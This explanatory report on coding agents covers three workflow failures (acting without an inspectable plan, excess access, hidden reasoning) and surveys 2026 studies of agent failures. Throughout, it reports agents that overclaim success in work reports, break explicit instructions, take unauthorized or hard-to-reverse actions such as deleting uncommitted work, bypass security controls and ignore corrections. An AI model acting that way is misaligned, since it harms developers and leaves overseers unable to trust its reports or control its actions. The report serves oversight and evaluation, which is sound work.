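# Coding agents that act without a plan, hold too much access or hide their reasoning

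## What are the three failures?

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call other services over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the cloud agent in GitHub Copilot. With an older coding assistant, a developer asked a question, read the suggestion and made the change by hand. Microsoft's *Define agentic AI in the SDLC* (software development lifecycle) defines an agent as a system that holds a goal across several steps, picks the intermediate steps, uses tools and leaves durable results in a code repository.

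The three failures are planless execution, in which an agent starts changing code before anyone can inspect a plan; over-permissioned agents, which hold credentials that give them more access than their tasks require; and hidden reasoning, in which an agent hands over a finished change without explaining how it came about. The terms come from Microsoft's *Foundations of Agentic AI in GitHub*, a training module for people who build software on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many teams store and review code.

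### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes the process. The harness opens the conversation with instructions that the user normally does not see, including a description of the available tools and the format for requesting one. When the model's output contains a tool request, the harness extracts it, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then generates its next output from the longer text. It keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to supply the conversation again each time.

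*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex. Each query to the model returns either a tool call, after which the loop repeats, or a message to the user, which ends the loop and returns control to them. The agent can make hundreds of tool calls before that message, and the loop itself doesn't require anyone to look at them.

An operator can review or refuse a model's tool calls only if the harness provides a way to do so. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation that the model selects the tools, while the operator decides whether the calls may run. The operator can approve some tools in advance, block others and have the harness ask about the rest. When a call is refused, the harness returns a rejection message as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

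### One bug fix, from request to merge

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a small repair. A developer asks the model to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. The model requests the command that runs the project's tests, and the harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model next requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. It then requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests, which all pass. With nothing left to request, it reports that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass.

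The repaired file is now on one developer's machine. On a shared project, the agent then puts its edit on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the main code, and opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it. The main part of the pull request is the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. To push the branch and open the pull request, the agent needs a credential, usually a token that GitHub accepts as proof of what its holder is allowed to do.

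The pull request then triggers continuous integration (CI), which runs automated builds, tests and scans on the proposed change. A person reviews the diff. If the change touches a sensitive part of the project, a CODEOWNERS file can route it to the people responsible for that part. When the checks pass and the reviewers approve, somebody merges the fix. Microsoft's *Describe GitHub as the system of record and control plane* notes that reviews and checks block a merge only where an administrator has made them required.

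Suppose, to add a detail to Anthropic's example, that the tests failed because they expect a login session to expire after 30 minutes and the code allows 60. Either the code is wrong or the tests are out of date. The agent assumes the tests are right and changes 60 to 30. But the team had deliberately lengthened the session the week before and hadn't updated the tests.

### Planless execution

Microsoft's *Identify responsibilities, risks, anti-patterns, and traceability needs*, one unit of the module, defines the three failures. In programming, an anti-pattern is a common practice that tends to end badly. Planless execution means the agent begins changing code "without a clear, inspectable approach".

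In the login fix, the agent went straight from reading the test output to editing the code. If it had first shown one line saying that the tests were right and that it would shorten the session to 30 minutes, the developer who had lengthened the session could have objected. Without that line, the developer can object only after the edit is made, if at all.

An agent can work this way without disobeying anyone. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a plan mode, in which the model explores the project and proposes an approach without editing the source files. But recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second program, a classifier, reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The classifier is unlikely to classify changing a 60 to a 30 as risky when the user has asked the agent to repair that file.

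The model may well have planned. Many current models generate text about a problem before they answer or act, and Codex has a built-in tool for updating a task plan. In the login fix, the model could have weighed both explanations of the failing tests at some length and settled on the wrong one. But the supervisor still had no plan to review. The glossary in Microsoft's *Introduction* to a companion module on agent architecture distinguishes planning, which is something an agent does, from a plan, which is a document that sets out the goal, scope, steps, risks and means of validation. A supervisor needs that document because she cannot object to a process she never sees.

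An inspectable plan, in the strict sense, is a statement of approach, scope and assumptions that a person can read before the agent changes anything. Microsoft's remedy for planless execution is a pull request template with a section for the plan, which an agent can fill in after it has written the code. An explanation written then may be good, but it comes too late for anyone to prevent the edit.

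### Over-permissioned agents

Microsoft defines an agent as over-permissioned when the agent itself, its workflow token or its tools' credentials have broader access than necessary. The login fix requires only permission to read and edit one project, run its tests, push one branch and open one pull request. Engineers use the term "least privilege" for granting only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts.

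A coding agent may have more access than its task requires. According to Anthropic, when a developer starts Claude Code in a terminal, it can run any command that the developer could run. If the developer's machine holds a password for the production database, an agent asked to fix a login test could reach the live data in a few commands. The agent gets this access by running in the developer's terminal, even if nobody decided to grant it.

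The same issue takes a different form for agents that run on GitHub's servers. According to Microsoft, an agent's token and tool credentials often determine what it can do there. Microsoft's *Control and operate agents* gives the example of a restricted token that can read the code and write to pull requests. An automated reviewer with that token could comment on the login fix but could not push a commit.

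Restrictions may also cover less than an operator thinks. Codex, for example, has a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network an agent can reach. But Bolin notes that the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. External tools that a user connects must enforce their own limits.

Unlike the other two failures, excess access is a condition rather than an event. An agent can hold the database password for months without using it. The harm comes when something else goes wrong, because the agent's access determines which systems a mistake can affect. A wrong edit to auth.ts is easy to undo because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that these copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

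### Hidden reasoning

Microsoft defines the third failure as a workflow that exposes only the diff, without the plan, the assumptions, the decision points or the circumstances in which the agent ran. The module's quiz gives the example of a diff that arrives with no plan, assumptions or execution context. The failure's name is the most misleading of the three because it suggests a model that conceals its thoughts.

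The reviewer of the login fix would see one number replaced by another and a message that the tests pass, but not that the agent had two explanations to choose from. If the agent had added one sentence to the pull request ("assumes the 30-minute limit in the tests is current"), she would have known what to check.

Such records often exist but never reach the reviewer. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine. Someone with that file could reconstruct which commands ran and in what order, but a colleague reviewing the pull request on GitHub does not have it unless someone attaches it. A team can fix this kind of hidden reasoning by deciding which records must be attached to a change.

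The other sense concerns the model's own intermediate text, often called its chain of thought, over which a team has less control. In the sample data that Bolin prints, the model's reasoning comes back to the user's machine as a short summary and a block of encrypted content that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation outgrows the space available to the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes another opaque item of this kind. Anthropic lets developers choose whether to receive the text of the model's thinking.

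These two senses are worth keeping apart because the remedy for one does little for the other. A pull request with a plan, a list of assumptions and a link to the test logs satisfies Microsoft's definition even if nobody has read the model's private text. A reviewer who read a full transcript of that text would still not know which commit the tests ran against. Whether the text faithfully describes what drove the model's choices is a separate question.

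Planless execution and hidden reasoning overlap. A pull request that contains only a diff shows both, and Microsoft prescribes a visible plan for both. They differ in when the information is missing. An agent can depart from an approved plan halfway through and leave no record of it, or start without a plan and still keep a complete log.

### Blind trust in automation

Microsoft lists a fourth pattern, blind trust in automation, which describes people rather than the agent. They treat a passed check as proof that a change is complete, appropriate and low in risk, even though checks validate only what they were designed to detect.

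The login fix shows how this lets the other failures through. The three tests pass in CI because the agent worked on the file until they did. They contain the same outdated number that misled the model, so the green mark on the pull request makes the mistake look correct. Ordinary tests don't check whether a person saw a plan before the edit, whether the agent's token could also have deleted the repository, or what the agent assumed about session lengths. A team that merges on the green mark alone skips human review, the one step where somebody might have asked about these things.

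Microsoft's *Explain the agent lifecycle* says that evaluation must rest on signals from the development system, never on the agent's confidence. An agent's loop ends when the model produces a closing message, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the result of an ordinary session as something the model "believes works", with the user left to check it. Test results are better evidence than the model's belief, but they show only whether the code passes the tests, and the tests were the problem in the login fix.

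Microsoft's module *Apply the contributor model to agent-generated work* warns against accepting or rejecting work because a machine produced it. It recommends that reviewers ask the same questions about an agent's pull request as they would about a colleague's: whether it solves the intended problem, whether its scope makes sense, and whether the right people have looked at it. The module also gives a telltale sign and a set of GitHub controls for each failure pattern.

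| Pattern | Sign in GitHub | Controls that Microsoft recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Planless execution | A diff with no plan or rationale | A plan section in the pull request template; review before merge |
| Over-permissioned agents | Workflows that can write to the repository or read secrets broadly | A least-privilege token; human approval before access to protected environments; limits on who can start workflows |
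| Hidden reasoning | No trail of assumptions, scope or decisions | A plan; links to workflow runs; decisions recorded in comments |
| Blind trust in automation | Merging because CI passed | Checks combined with code owners, required reviews and approvals that match the risk |

Every entry in the right-hand column is a GitHub feature or a way of using one, which is natural in a course about GitHub but also a reason for some caution. The grouping comes from practitioner training, not experiments. The course prepares candidates for a certification exam, and Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam GH-600* includes identifying and mitigating "common anti-patterns in agents" among the skills tested. Microsoft asserts that early agent systems commonly fail in these ways but reports no data and no method for arriving at the list. Nothing shows that the categories are complete, and they certainly overlap.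 They are useful names for problems that engineers can recognise, but how often each problem occurs would have to be measured.

### Faults of the model and faults of the workflow

Two things went wrong in the login fix. The model treated an outdated test as correct, and the team had arranged its work so that nobody could see the mistake in time to stop it. The training material makes this distinction throughout. When an agent's change passes CI and later breaks something, Microsoft wants the team to ask whether the agent erred and also whether the system made the mistake "understandable and preventable".

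The three failures come mostly from the workflow. Someone chose settings under which the agent edits before it plans, someone issued it a broad token, and nobody asked it to list its assumptions. A more capable model would help by misjudging less often, but its token would be just as broad and its pull request could explain just as little. Requiring a visible plan doesn't ensure that the plan is correct, either.

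Microsoft advises teams to design on the assumption that agents will misunderstand tasks. This favors limits that do not depend on the model's judgment. Microsoft's *Separate planning, reasoning, and execution* classifies an instruction not to edit files as guidance, and a list of permitted tools that omits the editing tool as enforcement. Hooks can also enforce limits. A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a set point, such as before each tool call, and it can block the call regardless of the model's reasoning.

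The two kinds of fault are not always easy to separate. The exam guide sorts the causes of agent failures into reasoning errors, tool misuse, and problems of context or environment, and the login mistake could be either a reasoning error or a context problem. If the team hadn't recorded its decision about session length in the repository, a careful human newcomer might have made the same change. When an agent finds a stray database password and uses it, both kinds of fault are present, because somebody left the password exposed and the model chose to use it.

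Microsoft states clearly that people are responsible for the result, namely those who defined the task, set the permissions, chose and configured the controls, and approved the change. For the login fix, these could be four different people, and the one who approved it may have seen only a diff. Microsoft therefore also demands an audit trail, the linked records that let a team reconstruct a change and its approval. It presents the principle as a rule for running a team and makes no legal argument for it. Its list of responsible people does not include the companies that train the models and build the harnesses.

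## How often do coding agents fail in these ways?

Microsoft named these three failures but gave no figures for how often they happen. Two large studies do give figures, but they use different categories and count complaints rather than agent runs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched the logs of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents for moments when a developer objected. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work, and then surveyed 73 experienced users.

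These studies are good evidence of which problems developers complain about and how much harm those problems do. They can't show what fraction of all runs go wrong, and smaller studies that directly checked agents' work suggest that many problems never lead to a complaint.

### 20,574 sessions

The sessions come from 1,639 code repositories. Most of the logs (14,789) come from SpecStory, a tool that saves an agent's chat history as text files, which some developers commit to public repositories. The other 5,785 come from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions from open-source developers. About 12,200 sessions took place inside a code editor such as Cursor and the rest on the command line, mostly in Claude Code.

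Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. They don't count an episode if nobody objected, however badly the agent behaved. This rule is sensible because the developer can usually tell whether an agent's choice was wrong for the project, while a stranger reading the log often can't.

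GPT-5.4, a language model, read each session as a whole, because an objection in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. It had to support every episode with direct quotations. This produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them mistaken. When the researchers inspected a hundred by hand, they found that the model had flagged behavior the developer hadn't minded. It had also faulted agents for things that couldn't be confirmed from the log, such as failing to make an edit that may have been made outside the transcript.

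So they ran a second pass, which removed any record whose quotations did not support its claim. That left 16,118 episodes, 54% of the candidates. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. They also rated how completely the method had found the valid episodes in 30 sessions, and the average was 1.77 out of 2.

The same model then labelled each episode by symptom, cause, damage and resolution. An episode can show several symptoms, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column is an interpretation and not part of the study.

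| Symptom | All episodes | Editor | Command line | Nearest of Microsoft's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | Over-permissioned agents, loosely |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | Planless execution, loosely |
| Misreports its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | Hidden reasoning, in part |
| Writes faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | None |
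| Misdiagnoses the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | Planless execution, in part |
| Does more than asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | Planless execution; over-permissioned agents |
| Issues malformed commands | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | None |

These are shares of episodes, not of sessions, so a session in which a developer objected to three broken instructions counts three times and a smooth session isn't counted. A session was also more likely to contain an episode if the previous session in the same repository had contained one (52%, against 34% otherwise). So between about a third and a half of the sessions that followed another in the same repository had at least one visible breakdown.

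### How well the symptoms fit the three failures

The main cause related to planning is premature action, in which the agent acts before it has learned enough about the current state of the project. The model assigned this cause to 11% of episodes, and it accounts for 41% of the wrong diagnoses. For example, when particular files make a build fail, an agent might wrongly decide that the cache is stale and start fixing the cache.

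Overreach is closer to what Microsoft describes. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document's aspect ratio, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape. A one-line plan would probably have prevented this. Misread intent also fits Microsoft's description, at least in part, because in 44% of those episodes the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got a page with infinite scrolling.

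But none of these labels records whether the agent showed anyone a plan. An agent can look at too little of the project, get a confident plan approved and still act prematurely. It can also start editing without a plan and get everything right, leaving the developer nothing to object to.

Broken instructions make up the largest category. Much of it has nothing to do with access, although the name suggests an agent exceeding its authority. It includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, ignored a to-do list they were supposed to reuse, or turned a small database change into a full migration. Narrower credentials would not have prevented the first two failures, and probably not the third.

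Some agents did have powerful access. One that was helping with passwordless login repeatedly changed the cloud configuration in ways that recreated, or threatened to recreate, the store of user accounts, and the developer said that earlier user data had been destroyed. This access may not have been excessive, because a developer who wants changes to login infrastructure may have good reason to let the agent reach it. Undercounting excess access is the more important problem, because a log of complaints can't show access that an agent holds but never uses.

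This category matches hidden reasoning better, but still only partly. It covers agents that misstate their own work, usually by claiming success too early. One developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a task was complete. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, and the developer replied with an error about a missing database column. Reports like this leave the reviewer worse informed than no report would. But the category leaves out the case Microsoft has in mind, where an agent hands over a diff without explanation, because that agent has made no claim that could be false.

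### How much harm the episodes did

In 90.50% of episodes, the agent's mistake made the developer do extra reading, checking or arguing, or reduced their trust in the agent, but did not damage the code or any other system. In 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse.

Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority. One finalized a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the repository, such as a live service, whereas three quarters of the easily reversed damage stayed within the code or task at hand. Broken instructions are mostly an irritation, but the few severe cases come largely from actions that should have required authorization.

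The study's own checks give some reason to doubt the figure of 11. Severity was the model's least accurate label, matching the experts' labels only 64% of the time. When Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode had only wasted effort or had done reversible damage. Both models classified less than 2% of episodes as hard-to-reverse damage, which is reassuring, but 2% of 16,118 would be more than 300 episodes. Session logs also miss damage discovered after the session ends.

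Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% and corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%. The study's design would produce a split close to this anyway, because an episode generally enters the dataset when a developer objects. The dataset therefore mostly misses mistakes that agents notice and fix before anyone complains.

Tang and colleagues warn that the low rate of damage doesn't show that agents are safe, because developers were catching mistakes before they spread. The warning is fair, since sessions in which a developer was watching closely enough to complain are poor evidence of what happens when an agent works unattended.

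### Editors and command lines

Developers objected more often in editors (0.132 episodes per user turn) than on the command line (0.051). Complaints about faulty code were nearly three times as common in editors as on the command line. Failures to follow instructions made up almost half of command-line episodes but under a third of those in editors.

Command-line agents probably don't disobey more per turn than agents in editors. Multiplying the rates by the shares gives roughly 4 broken instructions per 100 user turns in editors and 2.5 on the command line. This comparison is rough because people tend to give command-line agents broader tasks, so a turn is not the same amount of work in both places. A fair comparison would need the number of actions each agent took, but the published rates are per turn.

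Where the damage occurred matters more for questions of access. Among episodes with system damage, 7.82% on the command line affected something external, compared with 1.60% in editors. Damage to the wider project, such as work committed to the wrong branch, accounted for 31% of these episodes on the command line and 13% in editors. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the broader reach of command-line agents, which more often deploy software, manage versions and call outside services.

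That explanation is plausible, but the two groups also differ in which agents people used and what they used them for. As a partial check, the researchers compared editor and command-line sessions within the SpecStory data alone. The differences were in the same direction, though some were smaller. For instance, broken instructions made up 45% of command-line episodes, down from 49% in the original comparison.

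### A falling rate and a growing share

The number of episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted line drops by about 0.1 episodes per turn over a year, or roughly one fewer objection for every ten developer messages. Over the same period, broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the share involving faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank.

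A problem's share of all episodes can rise even as the problem becomes rarer, if other problems decline faster. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 turns once produced 100 episodes, 30 of them broken instructions, and a year later 1,000 turns produce 60 episodes, 24 of them broken instructions. The number of broken instructions has fallen from 30 to 24, but their share has risen from 30% to 40%. In the real data, broken instructions per turn would have risen only if their share grew faster than the overall rate fell, and the published trends in shares don't show whether it did.

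The evidence of an increase is stronger for broken instructions than for false reports. The share of broken instructions rose significantly in both editor and command-line sessions, but the share of false reports rose significantly only when the researchers pooled the two. Command-line sessions have more false reports than editor sessions and are concentrated in the later months, so some of the increase in false reports may reflect a shift toward command-line sessions.

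Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards what is easy to check. Tests can show whether code works, but it is harder to score whether an agent respected a request or described its work honestly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) adds that if graders prefer a report that claims complete success to one that admits partial coverage, training would not only fail to reward the admission but penalize it. The paper does not test whether this causes overclaiming, but it notes that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions.

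### What Reddit users complain about

Mittal and colleagues count a failure when an agent acting for someone departs from that person's expectations of how the work should be done. They exclude outages, general complaints and cases where the model couldn't solve the problem. Their study therefore has no direct equivalent of faulty code, a large category in the session logs.

The posts come from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or language models, and date from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers built a first list of categories from 120 posts, then had a language model search ever larger samples for failures the list didn't cover until it found no more. The resulting taxonomy, called MANDATE after the initials of its seven groups, has 23 categories. A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, just under 3% of all the posts. The researchers had tuned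 it to avoid false alarms, and in a test it missed about a third of the failures that human labelers found.

In the largest single category (15.4%), the agent keeps running without making progress, a problem that none of Microsoft's three failures covers. One user described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

Unlike the session study, the Reddit data distinguish between bad plans and departures from the expected course of work. Only 1.8% of the failures were bad plans, while another 11.5% were departures. These include cases where a user approved a plan and the agent quietly did something else, but also skipped steps that nobody had written down. Still, the data suggest that many users who get a plan then find that the agent doesn't keep to it.

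In 7.5% of the failures, the agent did work outside its task. In 4.2% it took a consequential action without asking, in 1.3% it bypassed a security control, and in 10.3% it gave a false account of what it had done. Almost none of the failures were recorded as excess access. The closest category, with 42 cases, covers agents that passed work to subordinate agents without authorization, sometimes giving them more permissions than the user had granted.

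On Reddit, the group that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% of reported failures to 21%, while Tang and colleagues saw the share of broken instructions grow in the session logs. Both trends can be true because each share also depends on how common other failures are. In the session logs, the share grew partly because faulty code, which Mittal and colleagues leave out, was becoming less common. On Reddit, complaints about runaway and wasteful agents grew, which pushed the other shares down. The categories also don't match exactly. Neither set of shares shows whether agents are getting better at following instructions.

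### What 73 users noticed

In the survey, Mittal and colleagues gave each participant short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories. Participants said whether they had experienced such a failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious they rated a category, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the categories). They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, and expected it to be hard to notice. They also rated acting without permission and misreporting completed work as serious and hard to notice.

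If that is right, complaints undercount the failures that matter most for access and hidden reasoning. But nobody tested whether people would notice these failures. Participants judged descriptions of about 150 words, with 14 to 17 people per category. Those who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, so some of the correlation may reflect fear of the unfamiliar. Participants could also report only the failures they noticed. Five of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls said they had experienced this, and the others may have experienced it without noticing.

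The survey also gives a strong reason not to treat the Reddit shares as frequencies. The ranking of failures on Reddit was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with the ranking by how many participants had experienced them. Unprompted recall was also a poor guide to frequency. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but no participant had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure unprompted. Mittal and colleagues therefore use the posts to identify kinds of failure and don't claim that they show how common each one is.

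### What nobody complained about

In the login fix, the agent shortened a login session to 30 minutes and all the tests passed. The log of the agent's work would contain no episode if the developer accepted the change, or if she spotted the mistake and changed the number back without comment. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they miss such cases, and add that they miss some kinds of failure more than others. People tend to speak up when an agent ignores an instruction, but they often just fix a small coding error in the editor. The study may therefore overstate the share of failures that involve broken instructions. The developers in the sample also chose to publish their logs, so they are unlikely to be typical, and private company projects are largely missing.

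In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked directly for false reports. They drew 500 random sessions from the SWE-chat data and, where possible, took one work report from each, whether or not the user had objected. One researcher compared every report with the record of what the agent had done, and another verified the result. Of 435 usable reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

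The logs that Tang and colleagues studied contain about 3,600 visible complaints about false reports in 20,574 sessions, or fewer than one for every five sessions. Developers probably don't complain about most unfaithful reports, though this conclusion rests on a rough comparison with Yang and colleagues' count. That count also includes unsupported claims, some of which will have turned out to be true, but it covers only one report per session, and a long session can contain many.

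When agents misreport their work, they also usually overstate their success. Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the agents had claimed completion in all nine final reports that the record contradicted. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which they admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but a reviewer with limited time would do better to check the claims of success.

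An experiment is the best way to check how often agents act beyond their task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, wrote 500 harmless assignments that contained traps. In one, the agent has to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of production credentials. The researchers logged all of the roughly 7,500 runs, so they know how many went well, which nobody can learn from complaints.

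Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took an unauthorized action in between 5.4% and 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, did so in between 0.2% and 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. These rates come from tasks designed to elicit unauthorized actions, with the permission gates switched off, so we can infer little from them about ordinary work in Claude Code's auto mode. They do show that failure rates differ too much between products for a single figure to represent all coding agents.

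On a matched set of tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch. When Qu and colleagues removed that statement and changed nothing else, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. Developers rarely write out such limits, so a test that includes them will make agents look more careful than they are in practice.

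## What goes wrong without an inspectable plan?

Developers often leave many details out of their requests besides limits on what an agent may touch. The agent can ask about a missing detail or choose an answer itself. If it chooses without showing anyone a plan, the developer first sees the choice in the finished code, when many other edits may already depend on it.

### From "add pagination" to ten changed files

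One developer in Tang and colleagues' session logs asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling. Suppose the page lists a shop's 40,000 orders. Most web developers would take "add pagination" to mean numbered pages with links between them. An agent might take it to mean only that the page should stop loading every order at once, which infinite scrolling also achieves by fetching another batch whenever the reader nears the bottom. The request allows either reading. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), real requests are frequently underspecified, and agents handle them poorly, wasting computation or failing the task.

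The agent chooses infinite scrolling, perhaps without generating the alternative. It doesn't tell the developer, because nothing in its loop requires it to. It first edits the server code that fetches orders. Infinite scrolling commonly uses a cursor, which means the browser sends a marker for the last order it has and the server returns the next fifty. Code written this way doesn't count the orders or use page numbers.

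The agent bases every later step on the cursor. It changes the database query, the server's response format, the browser code that requests orders and the component that displays them. It adds a helper that detects scrolling. It writes tests to check that reaching the bottom loads fifty more orders, and the tests pass.

The agent may discover that an existing export feature asks for orders by page number. It might note that the two schemes conflict, then add a small adapter so that the export keeps working. *Strained Coherence* (2026) uses its title as the term for this behavior, in which an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict in its reasoning and then proceeds without resolving it. The adapter hides a good clue that the rest of the project expects numbered pages.

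A coding agent might interpret "pagination" as scrolling and send the developer a pull request that touches ten files without stating that interpretation. The closest hint is a parameter called "cursor". Microsoft warns that reviewers who see only the final diff can no longer check the intent early, spot misunderstandings quickly or control the scope.

Anyone who opens the page will notice that the pagination numbers are missing. The login fix was harder to check because a session that expires after 30 minutes looks just like one that expires after 60 until somebody waits half an hour.

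### Correcting the choice early or late

A developer who reads the agent's plan before the first edit can correct it in one sentence. If the agent plans to load more orders as the user scrolls, she can reply that she wants numbered pages, and there is no code to undo.

If the same reply comes after the agent has edited ten files, it means a lot of rework. Numbered pages usually need a total count, which the server doesn't compute. They also need a way to jump straight to page 7, and a cursor can't do that without the last order on page 6. The agent has to redo the query, the responses, the browser code and the component, then rewrite tests that now enforce the wrong behavior. The export adapter is no longer needed, but the agent may well leave it in because it breaks nothing.

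The developer could instead discard the branch and start again with a clearer request. An agent might redo the work in minutes, so a late correction wastes far less time than it would with a colleague who had spent a week on the feature. But the developer has still spent time reading ten files, and she can start again only if she notices the mistake. If she corrects the existing run, the agent may not follow the correction. *Wink* (2026) examines attempts to correct misbehaving coding agents and found that the agent disregarded the correction in 37% of the runs that didn't recover.

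*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on timing. Its 100 tasks are built from real freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a second language model that knows the full requirements. It passes a task only if the finished software passes every test. Li and colleagues ran two inexpensive models under four conditions.

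| Share of tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time during coding | 26% | 13% |
| All questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements given at the start | 75% | 71% |

The two middle rows are surprising because being allowed to ask questions at any time shouldn't hurt an agent, which could still ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that agents which learn requirements while coding confuse their old assumptions with what the client currently wants. As evidence, they found that these agents also answered questions about the requirements less accurately (59% against 72% for Luna, and 51% against 73% for Flash).

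The agents chose what to ask and when, so this isn't a clean comparison of the same correction given early and late. Those that could postpone their questions may just have asked worse ones. Both models were also among the weakest of the nine Li and colleagues tested, and stronger models may handle late answers better.

Asking questions first doesn't replace a plan, either. On average, the nine models stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. An agent that has already assumed pagination means scrolling has no reason to ask about it. A plan can expose a choice the agent didn't know it was making, but only if the plan is specific. "Add pagination to the orders page" would not have shown the developer that the agent meant scrolling.

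### When failures begin and when they show

Pagination is a single, convenient example. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs on 89 command-line tasks to find out how failures usually unfold. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each run, marking the decisive error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

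The median decisive error came at step 7 in runs with a median length of 27 steps. By about step 12, half of the runs could no longer recover. In runs where a visible sign appeared, it came at a median of about step 16.

Zhao and colleagues measured how many steps the agent had to recover in each run, and the median was one. In 39% of runs the agent had none, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Subtracting the median of 7 from the median of 12 gives a misleading five steps, because the run in the middle of one list is usually not the run in the middle of the other.

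In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the current directory wasn't in a repository.

Zhao and colleagues identified the "point of no recovery" by observing that the agent did not recover, and they say explicitly that recovery was not necessarily impossible. A developer who checked in at step 15 could have told the agent to move the files. So the figures show how quickly agents lose the chance to recover on their own, and a person may have much longer to intervene. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may make their decisive errors later or notice them sooner.

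Only 18% of the failed runs stopped promptly after passing that point. In another 24%, the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing, with a median of 21 further steps. On a real project, such repairs would also make the diff longer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an observer could catch failures as they happened. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs and asked whether each run was already past recovery. The model caught 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. For runs where the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. This makes sense, because an agent competently building the wrong thing looks fine to an observer who doesn't know the requirements. Even with the requirements, the model missed most failures,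 so a developer who relies on watching the agent's commands will probably miss many too.

### Acting too early

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) looked for signs of premature editing in 9,374 runs by 19 agents, built from 14 models and eight harnesses. Nearly all the agents attempted the same 500 bug fixes in open-source Python projects, so the researchers could compare agents on the same bug.

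Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to fix more bugs (a correlation of 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to fix fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more time on testing also tended to fix more bugs (0.50), although one agent fixed 78% of the bugs while spending almost no steps on tests.

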